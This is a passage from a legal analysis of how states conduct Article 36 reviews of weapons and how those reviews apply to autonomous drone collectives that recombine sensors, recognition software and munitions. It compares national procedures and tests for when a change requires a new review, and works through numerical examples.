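| On what evidence | The weapon's design, expected effects and planned use | Industry data, plus tests and any further expertise the group requests | Includes reports that agencies must make on all their weapons projects |
| Effect of the result | The Army cannot field a weapon without a review; attorneys may recommend limits | A recommendation, with no appeal procedure | Approval or refusal, but only as advice; the agency can appeal to the government |

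Germany set up its steering group in March 2005. Other parts of the ministry, including equipment, planning and operations, send representatives who supply expertise and can propose projects for review. The group can also intervene during procurement. A separate project team supervises testing and remains throughout the product's life, so at least one body should know about later changes to the weapon.

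Germany will introduce a weapon only if there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which its forces could use it lawfully. This standard seems stricter than that of Lawand and colleagues but less strict than the one in the ICRC's position paper. A drone group that could be used lawfully in only one unusual setting would presumably fail the German test.

Sweden's delegation has a wider remit. It reviews weapons for the police and coast guard as well as the armed forces, including non-lethal weapons, and applies human rights and disarmament law alongside IHL. In 2015 it was carrying out two or three reviews a year. At that pace it could not review each arrangement of a drone group separately.

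Neither the German group nor the Swedish delegation can stop a weapon on its own authority, so a government could override a negative finding.

Britain, Switzerland and France also took part in the 2015 SIPRI seminar, where reviewing states compared their experience. Britain and Switzerland, like Sweden, see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on a peacekeeping mission may use a weapon for police work. This could matter for a collective that an army buys for war and later uses to guard a camp or control a crowd. The rules on force are stricter in law enforcement, so a configuration that is acceptable against an armoured column might be unlawful in those roles.

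### Australia's revised guide

Colonel Damian Copeland, who directed operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, wrote in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that until recently no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons. The force had just revised its internal weapons review guide to cover autonomous weapons.

The new guide has three parts. Part I defines terms, outlines the process and sets out the responsibilities of the people involved. Part II is for the legal officers who conduct reviews, and explains the traditional steps and Australia's legal obligations. Part III adds analysis for new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons, and is based on what Copeland calls a "functional review".

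Copeland had developed this idea in a thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, after concluding that the traditional review does not consider the targeting rules in detail and so cannot determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful.

The functional review examines the software one function at a time. It covers only the functions that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution regulate, so it would normally exclude steering around a hill. The review may come before the traditional steps or, if a state adds AI to a weapon it already has, after them. A state can also use it to apply its own policies, such as those on human control.

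Copeland lists eight elements that the step may include. To see how they work, imagine a drone whose software recognises armoured vehicles and decides to strike them. The reviewers would:

1. Identify the IHL rules that govern the function. For recognition, these are distinction and the duty to verify targets.
2. Identify the standard of compliance, such as how often the software may mistake a lorry for a troop carrier.
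3. Identify the operational context, for example open country by day or a village at dusk.
4. Obtain technical, functional and performance data, including error rates from trials.
5. Analyse the legal risk in each context. The error rate might be acceptable in open country and far too high in the village.
6. Decide how much human control the drone needs. An operator might have to confirm every target near houses.
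7. Confirm who is responsible, from the officer who activates the drone to the people who maintain its target profiles.
8. Identify problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that add to the legal risk.

The second element may be the hardest. Boulanin points out that a test can show whether software recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, but no general rule sets the rate required to pass. The required rate depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings.

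To analyse context, testers run the function through realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The results may show that the software performs a function lawfully in one situation but not in another, which reviewers can use to set conditions on its use. Copeland also recommends starting reviews early enough to advise designers at the outset and continuing them to monitor the weapon in service.

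In March 2024 Copeland wrote that Australia would try out the functional review over the next 12 to 24 months. The trial should have ended by March 2026, but the Defence Force does not appear to have published any results. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how long a functional review takes or whether one has ever changed a decision. The person who devised the method also wrote the main public account of it, so an independent assessment would be useful.

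### The expert meetings in Sydney and Geneva

Australia has also brought governments together to compare methods, first in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. To prepare for that meeting, researchers went through the written submissions that states had made since 2013 to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski report in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024) that the participants' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed in that time. The researchers drew 18 discussion points from the submissions, and the meeting expanded these into 30 non-binding "elements of possible good practice".

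The participants also identified challenges that autonomy creates for existing review methods. One was how to define the scope of a review when autonomy belongs to particular functions of a system or of a "system of systems". Another was where a legal review should end and a commander's legal advice begin, given that the weapon's functioning or surroundings may change during deployment. Both problems arise with a collective that recombines, but Sanders and Cavdarski list them for further work without proposing solutions. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the participants also concluded that more openness and information-sharing were the key to getting all states to carry out reviews.

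The second meeting, in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024, drew government and other experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists the themes that emerged, which include shared definitions, the difference between reviewing a weapon and reviewing a method, the security of the systems, and industry's role. The list does not include swarms or networked weapons. Work on the good-practice elements continued separately. Australia submitted a working paper on the meetings to the UN expert group in August 2024, according to a document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

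Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as a community of "like-minded States". Ukraine and Turkey, whose governments might have had direct experience of coordinated drones, did not attend the 2024 meeting. Ukraine's forces use Swarmer's coordination software in combat, and STM makes the Kargu in Turkey.

The Australian government convened a third meeting with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025. Government experts spent the first day presenting their national practices. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report of the meeting, also covers work by the ICRC, civil society and academics to support national reviews. The stated aim was again voluntary sharing, not a common procedure.

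### How many states review weapons?

The best estimate is still that about 20 states review their weapons, in line with the counts by The Strategist and Jevglevskaja. In 2015, Boulanin put the number of parties to the Protocol with a known review mechanism at 12 to 15. It is hard to tell whether the number has really grown since then, because Jevglevskaja's count includes states that have only said officially that they review weapons.

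Buchan knows of only two states outside the Protocol that carry out reviews, the United States and Israel. The true totals could be higher or lower, since a state may review its weapons without announcing it, or have a procedure it rarely uses.

Boulanin suggests several reasons why most parties do not comply. Some governments may be unaware of the duty or misunderstand it, and others lack money, lawyers or engineers. States without an arms industry may assume that the seller has already checked the weapon. Autonomous weapons make the shortage of resources worse because more complex systems are more expensive to test. Boulanin judges that only a few states could afford the necessary tests alone. States could reduce the cost by having the manufacturer run tests under agreed conditions, as the United States does with a military adviser present, or by using computer simulations. They could also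 share the work with allies, but they would have to reveal sensitive technical information.

### What outsiders cannot know

Even states that describe their procedures reveal little about individual reviews. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on any particular weapon. A colleague said the new process had begun but the details were classified. Outsiders therefore usually do not know which systems a state has reviewed, what evidence the reviewers had or what conditions they set.

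Some states allow more access. In Sweden, anyone can request the delegation's decisions and documents unless they are classified. Germany decides on access case by case. The Netherlands has tried to be more open about its reviews, as Rain Liivoja and Sean Watts mention in their introduction to Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024).

States have security reasons to keep weapons reviews secret, besides any wish to hide a bad decision. An enemy who knew the conditions under which recognition software fails could exploit them, and Boulanin expects the code in autonomous weapons to remain highly classified. Boulanin adds that states may withhold test results to avoid liability. As a compromise, Boulanin suggests that states publish their review procedures but keep individual reviews secret. That would help other governments set up reviews, but outsiders still could not tell whether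 the individual reviews were sound.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, found a lack of evidence that national reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. It also found no sign that states had followed the ICRC's recommendation to share information about weapons that failed review. Reviews may still have worked without outsiders knowing. If Swedish reviewers persuade an agency to change a design, for example, the result is an ordinary lawful weapon, and outsiders don't see what the review prevented. But secrecy also lets a government praise its reviews without having to show that they have ever stopped anything.

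Secrecy also makes it harder for allies to link their equipment lawfully. If one state has approved a munition only for use with certain sensors, an ally whose drone supplies the target data may not know about that restriction. The state firing the munition, in turn, may not know what limits the ally's reviewers placed on the drone.

### Do any of the procedures cover collectives that recombine?

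Boulanin, Copeland, and McKee and Colclough describe the American, German, Swedish and Australian procedures, and none of their descriptions includes a specific rule for a weapon whose parts change roles or links during operation. Australia's full guide is an internal document and may contain more than Copeland's summary. Boulanin discusses a related problem in testing. Engineers have to test the hardware and software separately and then the whole system, and if it depends on other systems, such as satellites or ground radar, they may need to analyse many scenarios in which different parts fail. These scenarios cover the loss of a part, but a collective may also replace the lost part and continue in a new configuration.

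Australia's functional review looks the most adaptable, because a reviewer can follow one function, such as recognising a target, wherever in the collective it takes place. But the performance data is hard to obtain. In the earlier example with six sensors and three programs, 63 combinations of sensor input and program could perform the recognition. The scenarios Copeland describes vary the surroundings but not the configuration. To try every combination in six settings of terrain and weather, testers would need 378 sets of tests, or 36 for the restricted version with only six combinations.

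A functional review could also miss the software that assigns tasks. Such a review covers only functions that the targeting rules regulate, and a reviewer might regard task assignment as only coordination, like navigation. But when the software assigns a strike to a drone with a larger warhead, it affects how many civilians the strike may harm. The duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon, so reviewers would have good reason to test task assignment too.

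## What is the thing under review when the weapon is a collective?

The item under review is obvious for a rifle, but a state reviewing a collective has to decide what the item is. It could review each component separately, the whole collective as one weapon system, the connecting software as a means of warfare, or swarming as a method of warfare. It can also do more than one of these. The choice affects what evidence reviewers see, and they can examine task-assignment software only if it is included in the item under review.

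| What the state reviews | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | A munition's wounds, a sensor's accuracy, a program's error rate | Faults that arise only when the parts are connected |
| The whole collective | Complete chains from sensor to munition, and their effects on one another | Parts that join later from outside, and chains that testers never tried |
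| The connecting software | The rules by which it selects sensors, programs and munitions | The munitions' physical effects, and behaviour that emerges between craft |
| Swarming as a method | Whether forces can generally attack in this way within the law | Defects in a particular sensor or link |

### Which parts belong to the weapon system?

Buchan finds that states read "weapon" in Article 36 broadly enough to include weapon systems, although the article does not mention them. Denmark's military manual, for example, requires a review of all weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems.

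Definitions of a weapon system vary widely. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes NATO's glossary, which includes the weapons and all the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. A 1979 US Army regulation included only the weapon and those necessary components that directly injure or damage something. A scout drone that finds targets for a missile could therefore belong to the missile's weapon system under NATO's definition, along with the drone's crew, but would not under the Army's, because the drone does not directly cause injury or damage. The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) has since replaced the 1979 regulation and expressly covers cyber weapon systems.

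Buchan uses a test that falls between these two definitions. A radar, sensor or program belongs to the weapon system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon, meaning it is critical to enabling an attack. The test comes from a 2017 working paper that the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. In their example, a reviewer of a missile must also consider a targeting sensor "acquired and installed as part of" the missile system.

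Buchan calls the boundary of the weapon system a rather academic question, because equipment outside it will probably need a review as a means of warfare anyway. The exception is a state like the United States, which reviews only "weapons or weapons systems". But the boundary can matter in other states too, because a state that reviews a sensor and a missile separately may approve both without anyone testing the missile on that sensor's data.

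Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system. Iron Dome identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, and works out when it can intercept them without dangerous debris. It then makes the final decision to engage and can correct the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan regards these functions as one weapon system because the chain from identifying the target to engaging it is continuous. The Protocol's definition of an attack covers acts of violence "in offence or in defence". This largely removes a possible doubt, mentioned in an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, about whether a defensive tool such as Iron Dome needs a review.

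Buchan's argument also fits a swarm that finds and strikes targets without further human intervention, because the chain from detection to strike is unbroken even if the craft that form it change. The argument fits less well if an operator confirms each target, as Fink and Westlake say happens with Swarmer's software. Individual sensors might still be integral to the munitions, but the operator's decision interrupts the chain, so Buchan's reason for treating everything as one system would no longer apply. If the software can work in either mode, the same drones might be one weapon system when they strike without confirmation and several weapons with a supporting means of warfare when an operator confirms each target.

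### What if a part is integral for only a few minutes?

In the Dutch and Swiss example, a sensor stays with its missile. In a collective, a scout drone might supply coordinates to a munition for four minutes and then go back to monitoring a road. If the integral-element test depends on what is connected at a given moment, the drone is part of the weapon system only for those four minutes. A reviewer cannot apply the test that way, because the review happens long before anyone knows which drone will connect to which munition.

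A better approach is to ask what the state built the drone to do. Lundgren and Wood argue for this in a related debate about what counts as an autonomous weapon system. They consider a missile-armed autonomous drone that its overseers send out only to observe, then switch to strike mode during the mission. They think it would be odd if the drone stopped being an autonomous weapon while it was observing, so they argue that the definition should depend on design and intended function. By the same reasoning, a scout drone built to pass targets to munitions is integral to the weapon system even when it is watching a road, and the reviewer should assess it together with those munitions.

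The drawback is that the weapon system can become very large. If any sensor can connect to any weapon, as Patt wanted, the design sets no boundary short of the whole force. The reviewer could set one based on expected use, including the links that the state plans or can reasonably foresee and leaving out those that are merely possible.

Lundgren and Wood make a similar distinction about an insurgent who rams a military gate with an autonomous car. They would say the insurgent is using the car as an autonomous weapon, but that this does not make it one. Likewise, if a unit improvised a link between a traffic camera and a munition, the camera would not become part of the weapon system. But the link would still affect where the munition landed, and the reviewers would never have examined it.

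### When do shared sensors and software count as a means of warfare?

A surveillance drone or recognition program may serve ten weapons without being part of any one of them. Whether it needs its own review then depends on what counts as a means of warfare. Lawyers commonly used to read "means and methods" together, as referring to a weapon's design and its use. The separate definition of means that Buchan uses comes from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. Klonowska notes in a 2022 post on the ICRC's law blog that this definition includes unarmed equipment such as mine-clearing vehicles. The definition has not settled the question, and in 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland still described what counts as a means, apart from weapons, as "up for debate".

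Under Buchan's more specific test, a system qualifies if it collects and processes information used in targeting. The Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? qualify, but software that maps terrain does not. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes.

Klonowska proposes four criteria, most formally in the chapter *Article 36* (2022). A state should review an item if it poses a challenge to the application of IHL, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. The first criterion is awkward as an entry test, because a state reviews an item partly to find out whether it causes legal problems. The criterion works if the state asks only whether the item might cause such problems.

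The blog post offers a more practical version of the third criterion, which is whether the item interprets, translates or filters information before people receive it. Target-recognition software does this, while a camera that only shows a video feed does not. Under this version, the recognition programs in a collective would need a review, as would any sensor with recognition software on board, but some of the other sensors would not.

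Whether software is integral can depend on the job it does. Klonowska gives the example of facial recognition software that tends to misidentify certain women. An army might run it alongside operations while its accuracy improves, but basing targeting decisions on it would be highly problematic. In a collective, a program can go from running alongside operations to being the basis for targeting decisions when another program fails. A reviewer would therefore have to judge it by the most demanding role it might take.

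Software can also change roles gradually. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe how Project Maven, an American system, began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and it later became a targeting tool. A legal review of Maven only as a video analysis tool might not have covered its use in targeting.

Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. They think the main difficulty is how forces use such systems, which generate many targets very quickly. This limits what a review of the software alone can achieve. A recognition program might have an acceptable error rate when three analysts check ten suggestions a day, but they could not check a thousand with the same care.

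Sharing software also spreads its faults. In the University of Amsterdam interview *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), Klonowska says that engineers constantly update military decision-support systems and usually cannot test the updated versions adequately. If four types of munition use the same program, a bad update affects all four, even if the munitions' reviewers had no reason to examine the program.

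In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, Biller and Schmitt (2019) compare cyber capabilities with how accepted weapons cause damage. They conclude that cyber capabilities cannot logically be weapons or means of warfare, although some cyber operations may be a method. They are discussing code for operations against computer systems. Software that connects a sensor to a bomb is a different case because the bomb causes the damage. But if a state extended their conclusion to this connecting software, it would have to review the software as part of a weapon system or through the method of using it.

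### What does a review of swarming as a method cover?

Buchan considers attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones a method of warfare. If so, one review could cover many configurations. A method is distinct from one unit's tactics, so the method would include a standing rule that any armed drone may take over a failed drone's target, but not a single instance of this over a particular village.

The reviewer could examine whether operators can supervise and call off an attack by many drones, and whether the drones might strike a target again after it has surrendered. These questions arise in nearly every configuration, but answering them would not show the reviewer that one type of camera confuses tractors with armoured vehicles.

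The duty to review methods also has weaker support outside the Protocol than the duty to review weapons. Biller and Schmitt report that the experts who wrote a 2013 manual on air and missile warfare thought customary law required states to review weapons before fielding them, but found too little state practice to extend that duty to methods. A similar group working on cyber operations was divided on methods.

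The United States does not specifically require reviews of new methods. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI in a questionnaire response that an attorney reviewing a weapon would often also review any new method proposed for using it. Commanders must also have legal advisers check their plans and rules of engagement. Lawyers could therefore examine swarming at several points, but if the armed forces adopted it without buying a new weapon, there might be no weapons review to prompt them to do so.

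### Who reviews a combination that crosses services or borders?

Even within one country, different offices may review the parts of a chain. According to the Department of Defense's reply, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force have separate review arrangements, each under its own senior lawyer. Within the Air Force, weapons in programmes with extra secrecy go to the service's General Counsel. DARPA's ACK software proposes links across the services, so it could connect a Navy sensor to an Air Force munition when no single office has assessed both.

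Coalitions make it harder to identify what should be reviewed. Britain reviews equipment it buys even when the seller's armed forces already use it and may have reviewed it. But a state that receives coordinates from an ally's drone has not bought the drone, and it would be hard to argue that the state "acquires" a sensor by using its data for four minutes. The ally may have reviewed the drone as a means of warfare without knowing which munitions it would guide. Both states could then have complied with Article 36 as governments usually understand it without either having reviewed the combination of drone and munition.

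States may be able to close this gap through the duty to review methods. If a state regularly fires on targets that allied sensors find, that practice is a general way of using its weapons, and lawyers can examine it before a joint deployment. They would need to know how accurate the ally's sensors are and how quickly the data arrives, which the ally may regard as secret.

It may be unclear which state is responsible for a given part. For example, one ally's recognition program might run on a second ally's drone and guide a third ally's munition. Air University asks what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system and how this affects state responsibility. The firing state is still responsible for its own attack, so it has the strongest reason to insist on seeing the evidence for the whole chain.

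### Why lawful parts do not guarantee a lawful combination

The invented collective described earlier has 13 components: 6 sensors, 3 programs and 4 munitions. A state that reviewed each component separately would need 13 assessments. A state that applied the US Army's 1979 definition literally would need only 4, because only the munitions cause damage.

Reviewing components settles some questions for every configuration. Compliance with the rule against superfluous injury depends mainly on the munition, so if a munition breaks that rule, no choice of sensor can make it lawful. In the version where programs can combine two sensors, rejecting one munition removes 63 of the 252 possible chains.

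The rule against indiscriminate weapons is different, because whether forces can direct a munition at a target depends on the whole chain. Suppose that:

- a sensor locates vehicles to within 5 metres
- a program identifies them reliably but takes 20 seconds, which does no harm in its approved use, monitoring traffic
- a munition lands within 5 metres of the coordinates it receives, and passed its review after trials in which its own launcher's radar supplied fresh coordinates.

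During an operation, the collective connects these three parts to attack a military lorry moving at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres a second. By the time the munition receives the coordinates, the lorry has travelled

10 × 20 = 200 metres.

The munition lands accurately where the lorry used to be, which may now be full of civilians. Every component has performed as well as it did in its own review. The same chain could hit a parked lorry, so it is not necessarily unlawful in all circumstances. But it needs a condition that nobody had reason to attach to any of the three components, such as a ban on use against moving targets.

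Reviewing components separately can also mean rejecting one that could be used lawfully in combination. A camera that identifies vehicles poorly at night might fail a review for night attacks, yet work well enough when a program combines its images with those from an infrared sensor. Approving every component therefore does not ensure that the combination is lawful, and some components may not need to pass on their own for it to be lawful.

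Reviewers who treated the collective as one weapon system could find the delay if they tested the relevant chain. Reviewers of the connecting software could find it by checking whether the software rejects old coordinates before it links a sensor to a munition. Rejecting old coordinates would protect even chains that nobody had tested, but only if the sensors reported the age of their data correctly. A review of swarming as a method could produce a general rule against striking moving vehicles on old data, but would not identify which chains are slow.

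If an ally owned two of the six sensors, 132 of the 252 chains would use at least one allied sensor. The firing state could review its own 11 components thoroughly and still lack evidence about more than half of the possible chains.

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods, so a party to the Protocol cannot choose one of these labels and ignore the others. The connecting software can reasonably be considered an integral element of the weapon system, since it determines which sensor guides which munition. If the United States accepted this reasoning, its reviewers would have to examine the software too, even though they do not review means of warfare as such.

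## When does a new combination require a new review?

Suppose a state reviews and approves a collective as one weapon system. A month later, the collective links a sensor to a munition in a way the reviewers never examined. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, so the state has to decide whether this link makes the system new or the earlier approval still covers it.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, consider it unsettled how large a change must be to call for another review. They point out that companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and update or retrain it while forces are using it. The question can therefore come up many times during one system's life.

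### How large does the change have to be?

According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again after a modification that changes its function or effects. Machine learning that affects target selection or engagement is one example. The reference to effects matters because a munition with a larger explosive charge does the same job as before but may harm people further away.

Britain's test is broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) provides for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. British lawyers also review data links and the software that processes target data, and a novel use of existing equipment may need a review too. If they decide that an item such as a new radio needs no review, they record the decision. They must still consider whether the item changes a related system's performance enough to require a review of that system.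 This suits collectives well, because a radio that is harmless on its own may allow an old sensor to guide an old munition.

The US Army allows more changes without a new review. McKee and Colclough explain that the original legal opinion no longer holds once soldiers have altered a weapon in service enough to substantially change its intended use or expected effects. Under the Army's regulation, an approval lapses when the weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request". Ronald Alcala, who teaches at West Point, quotes this passage in *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War.

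The regulation thus compares the weapon with the one that the reviewers approved, which matters when changes are small and frequent. Imagine a recognition program that mistook 1 per cent of civilian lorries for troop carriers when it passed its review. Each later update helps it to recognise more disguised vehicles but also raises the error rate by a tenth. After eight updates the rate is

1 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 per cent.

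No single update looks substantial, but the program now makes more than twice as many of these mistakes. A lawyer who compared each version only with the previous one could miss the increase.

Buchan would require a new review after a "material" change and would decide case by case which changes are material. A new review is needed if a state modifies software that passively defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs, but not if engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan concludes that states need not review AI-enabled weapons continuously, although Australia's guide and some scholars favour review throughout a weapon's life. But if a material change to a collective can happen at any moment, someone has to keep watching for it, even if formal reviews are rare.

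Nobody has defined "substantial" or "material" precisely. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and they ask at what point retraining a system on new enemy tactics requires a new review. In their example of tanks disguised with tyres, an update would let the software recognise the tanks again. The intended use is the same, so the Army's test might not require a new review unless the update also substantially affected what the weapon hits, for instance by making the software mistake farm trailers loaded with tyres for tanks. Under the British test, the update would need a review either way, because it gives the software a capability it lacked.

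### Can a combination be new if its parts are old?

A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva warned that modular weapons could escape review. The writer was responding to Andrew Hunter of CSIS, who had argued in Defense One that the United States needed more weapons it could modify quickly. Hunter wanted the Pentagon to be able to revise its requirements constantly, and expected the attributes of subsystems to matter more, in many cases, than those of the whole system. The blogger compared the result to an Ikea catalogue of cheap parts that fit everything else in the shop.

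The blogger feared that a state could patch existing systems together and claim that the combination was not new. Even if the state accepted that it was new, fast-track purchasing would put pressure on the review. Forces might then field combinations without understanding how the parts interact, and kill their own troops or large numbers of civilians.

If a state reviewed every part separately, it can claim that linking two of them changes no weapon, because the link modifies neither part. The claim is much weaker if the state reviewed the collective as one system, because a new link may well change that system's function. The British rule about related systems also makes the claim harder to sustain.

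Ukraine's improvised weapons provide a real example of old parts in a new combination. Ukrainian forces have adapted commercial drones to drop grenades. Some soldiers add 3D-printed fins to the grenades, while others put a grenade inside a plastic container that anglers use for bait and set the fuse to explode on impact. Alcala considers the drone, the grenade and the practice of dropping one from the other separately:

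- A commercial drone is not designed as a weapon, so an army arguably need not review it on purchase. Once soldiers have adapted it to carry grenades, it is arguably part of a weapon system and needs a review.
- A grenade needs a new review if the alterations change its mission, purpose or performance parameters so much that it is no longer the same weapon.
- Dropping grenades from drones may be a new method of warfare, which would need a review even if the grenade did not.

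On this analysis, a combination can be new even if all its parts are old, which answers the blogger's legal doubt. But this answer partly depends on the duty to review methods, which has weaker support outside the Protocol. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 fully binds them.

Alcala thinks only some alterations in the field need a full review. An artillery round that modestly increases a howitzer's range would not need one, but a round that soldiers have altered to scatter submunitions would. Alcala considers it unrealistic for a national authority to review every alteration during a war, and suggests that a legal adviser in the field could first decide whether a full review is necessary.

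Alcala also offers a different criterion, under which a new review is necessary when an alteration raises doubt about the weapon's legality. This criterion would suit collectives better than a test of mission, purpose and performance. In the earlier example of the moving lorry, the munition had the same mission and accuracy as before, so a lawyer who looked only for changes in the munition would find none. But a slow recognition program was sending it old coordinates, and a lawyer who knew about the 20-second delay would have good reason to doubt that forces could lawfully use this chain against moving targets.

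In practice, some alterations may get no legal review. Alcala cites a report that Ukrainian drone units share modifications in chat groups and then use them with little oversight. The ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and engineers together in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 to discuss such decentralised modification, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict. The participants considered how reviews can remain effective when forces update systems continually, but the notice does not mention an agreed threshold for a new review.

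### What can cyber weapons teach?

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Nicolò Borgesano compare AI systems with cyber tools. They explain that developers generally tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target and may have to modify it frequently, even during hostilities. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the international law on cyber operations, provides for a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects unchanged. Vestner and Borgesano propose the same standard for AI systems, but concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

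This standard has the advantage of measuring a change by its effects rather than the amount of code involved. Deleting the one line that makes a program reject old coordinates could matter more than rewriting its whole display.

The parallel with cyber tools is weaker on timing. People usually modify a cyber tool before they use it, so a lawyer can examine the new version during planning. Germany combines its reviews of cyber tools with operational planning. A collective, however, may change during the operation without anyone deciding to change it. A commander's lawyer could apply the Tallinn standard to the collective before launch, but would have to consider changes that had not yet happened.

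### Does a collective that changes sensors optimise or modify?

Another approach, devised for weapons that learn in service, distinguishes optimising from modifying. A weapon optimises its behaviour if it finds a better way to pursue a fixed goal. For example, if a gun learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, its goal is still to find and hit vehicles, so it needs no new review.

Learning that improves a weapon's performance counts as modification if it increases the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, a gun that learned to fire at vehicles closer to civilians than the original review allowed would have modified its behaviour, even if it hit more of its targets. Learning that exposes civilians to a new type of risk would also count as modification.

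A collective can modify its behaviour even when its goal stays the same. Suppose a collective that hunts troop carriers switches from a camera to a radar to identify them. The chain with the camera misidentifies 1 in 100 civilian lorries as troop carriers, while the chain with the radar misidentifies 4 in 100. If 200 lorries pass during the mission, the switch raises the expected number of mistakes from 2 to 8. The risk to civilians has quadrupled, so the collective has modified its behaviour. If the radar chain misidentified only 1 lorry in 200, the switch would be an optimisation.

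Switching from the camera to the radar might reduce errors overall but leave the system unable to detect the red cross on an ambulance, which the camera could detect. That is a new type of risk, so the switch would be a modification despite the lower error rate.

The distinction rightly focuses on the danger to civilians. But a state cannot use it to decide whether to examine the radar chain, because classifying the switch requires already knowing how that chain performs. The distinction works better for gradual learning, if engineers can build the limit into the software, for instance by preventing the gun from reducing its minimum distance from civilians.

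### How do the tests apply to the worked example?

The invented collective with 6 sensors, 3 recognition programs and 4 types of munition could change in many ways. Three of them show where the tests agree and where they differ:

- **Identical replacement:** a drone with a thermal camera crashes, and another of the same model, with the same camera and software, takes its place.
- **Sensor swap:** smoke blinds the camera that guides a munition, and a radar on another craft takes over.
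- **New designator:** a craft that has only watched a road begins to designate targets, meaning that it selects vehicles and sends their positions to a munition.

| Test | What requires a new review | Identical replacement | Sensor swap | New designator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | A modification that alters function or affects effects | No | Yes, if it affects target selection | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Any change in use or capability | No | Yes | Yes |
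| US Army | A modification that substantially changes intended use or anticipated effects | No | Only if the effects change substantially | Probably, if it counts as a modification |
| Buchan | A material change | No | Depends on the case | Yes |
| Alcala | A fundamental change in mission, purpose or performance | No | Only if performance changes significantly | Yes |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | A significant change | No | Only if it affects operational effects | Probably |
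| Optimising or modifying | A greater or new risk to civilians | No | Only if the risk rises or its type changes | Depends on the risk |

Under all the tests, replacing a drone with an identical one requires no new review. But if the drones learn on board, two of the same model may recognise targets differently, and replacing one with the other is then more like swapping a sensor.

The tests differ most on the sensor swap. The radar affects which objects the collective selects, so the ICRC's test would normally require a review. The British test would too, because the collective can now strike through smoke. Under the other tests, whether a review is required depends on how well the new chain performs.

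Suppose the state originally reviewed each munition with only one of the six sensors, but with all three programs. The other five sensors can form

5 × 3 × 4 = 60

chains that nobody has reviewed, out of 72 chains with a single sensor. Read literally, the British test could require lawyers to consider all 60. The US Army might need to review far fewer, but for many of the 60 it would have to run trials to find out whether the effects had changed substantially. A higher threshold therefore saves less work than it appears to. On the other hand, the work does not grow with every swap, since a chain that has passed a review is no longer new when the collective returns to it. A collective that swapped sensors 40 times in a day would still have at most 60 such chains to review.

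Most of the tests would require a review of the new designator. The change resembles Buchan's example of software that goes from guarding a network to pursuing attackers. But the Army's test, as McKee and Colclough describe it, applies when soldiers modify a system. If the craft always had the necessary data link and an operator selects it, the operator has arguably changed the craft's use without modifying anything. The British test expressly covers a change of use.

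American reviewers could still examine the craft as part of the weapon system. According to Alcala, the Army's current definition includes the components that a weapon needs to operate and that permit it to kill, injure or destroy. If a munition cannot find its target without the craft, the craft arguably meets this definition, which is broader than the one from 1979.

Whether the new designator is an optimisation depends on whether the state is reviewing the craft or the collective. The craft's goal has changed from watching a road to selecting targets, but the collective's goal is still to destroy enemy vehicles. For the collective, the change may therefore be only an optimisation, as long as the risk to civilians does not rise. A state that reviews the collective as a whole may thus find fewer modifications than one that reviews each craft.

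### Is a change that reviewers foresaw a modification at all?

A soldier who switches a rifle from single shots to automatic fire has not modified the rifle, because its designers provided both settings and the reviewers could examine both. Similarly, a collective that swaps sensors as its designers intended is working normally. The US Army's regulation supports this view, because if the review request described the swapping, the collective still matches the request after a swap. The rule that reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use also supports it, since the state expects the collective to swap sensors.

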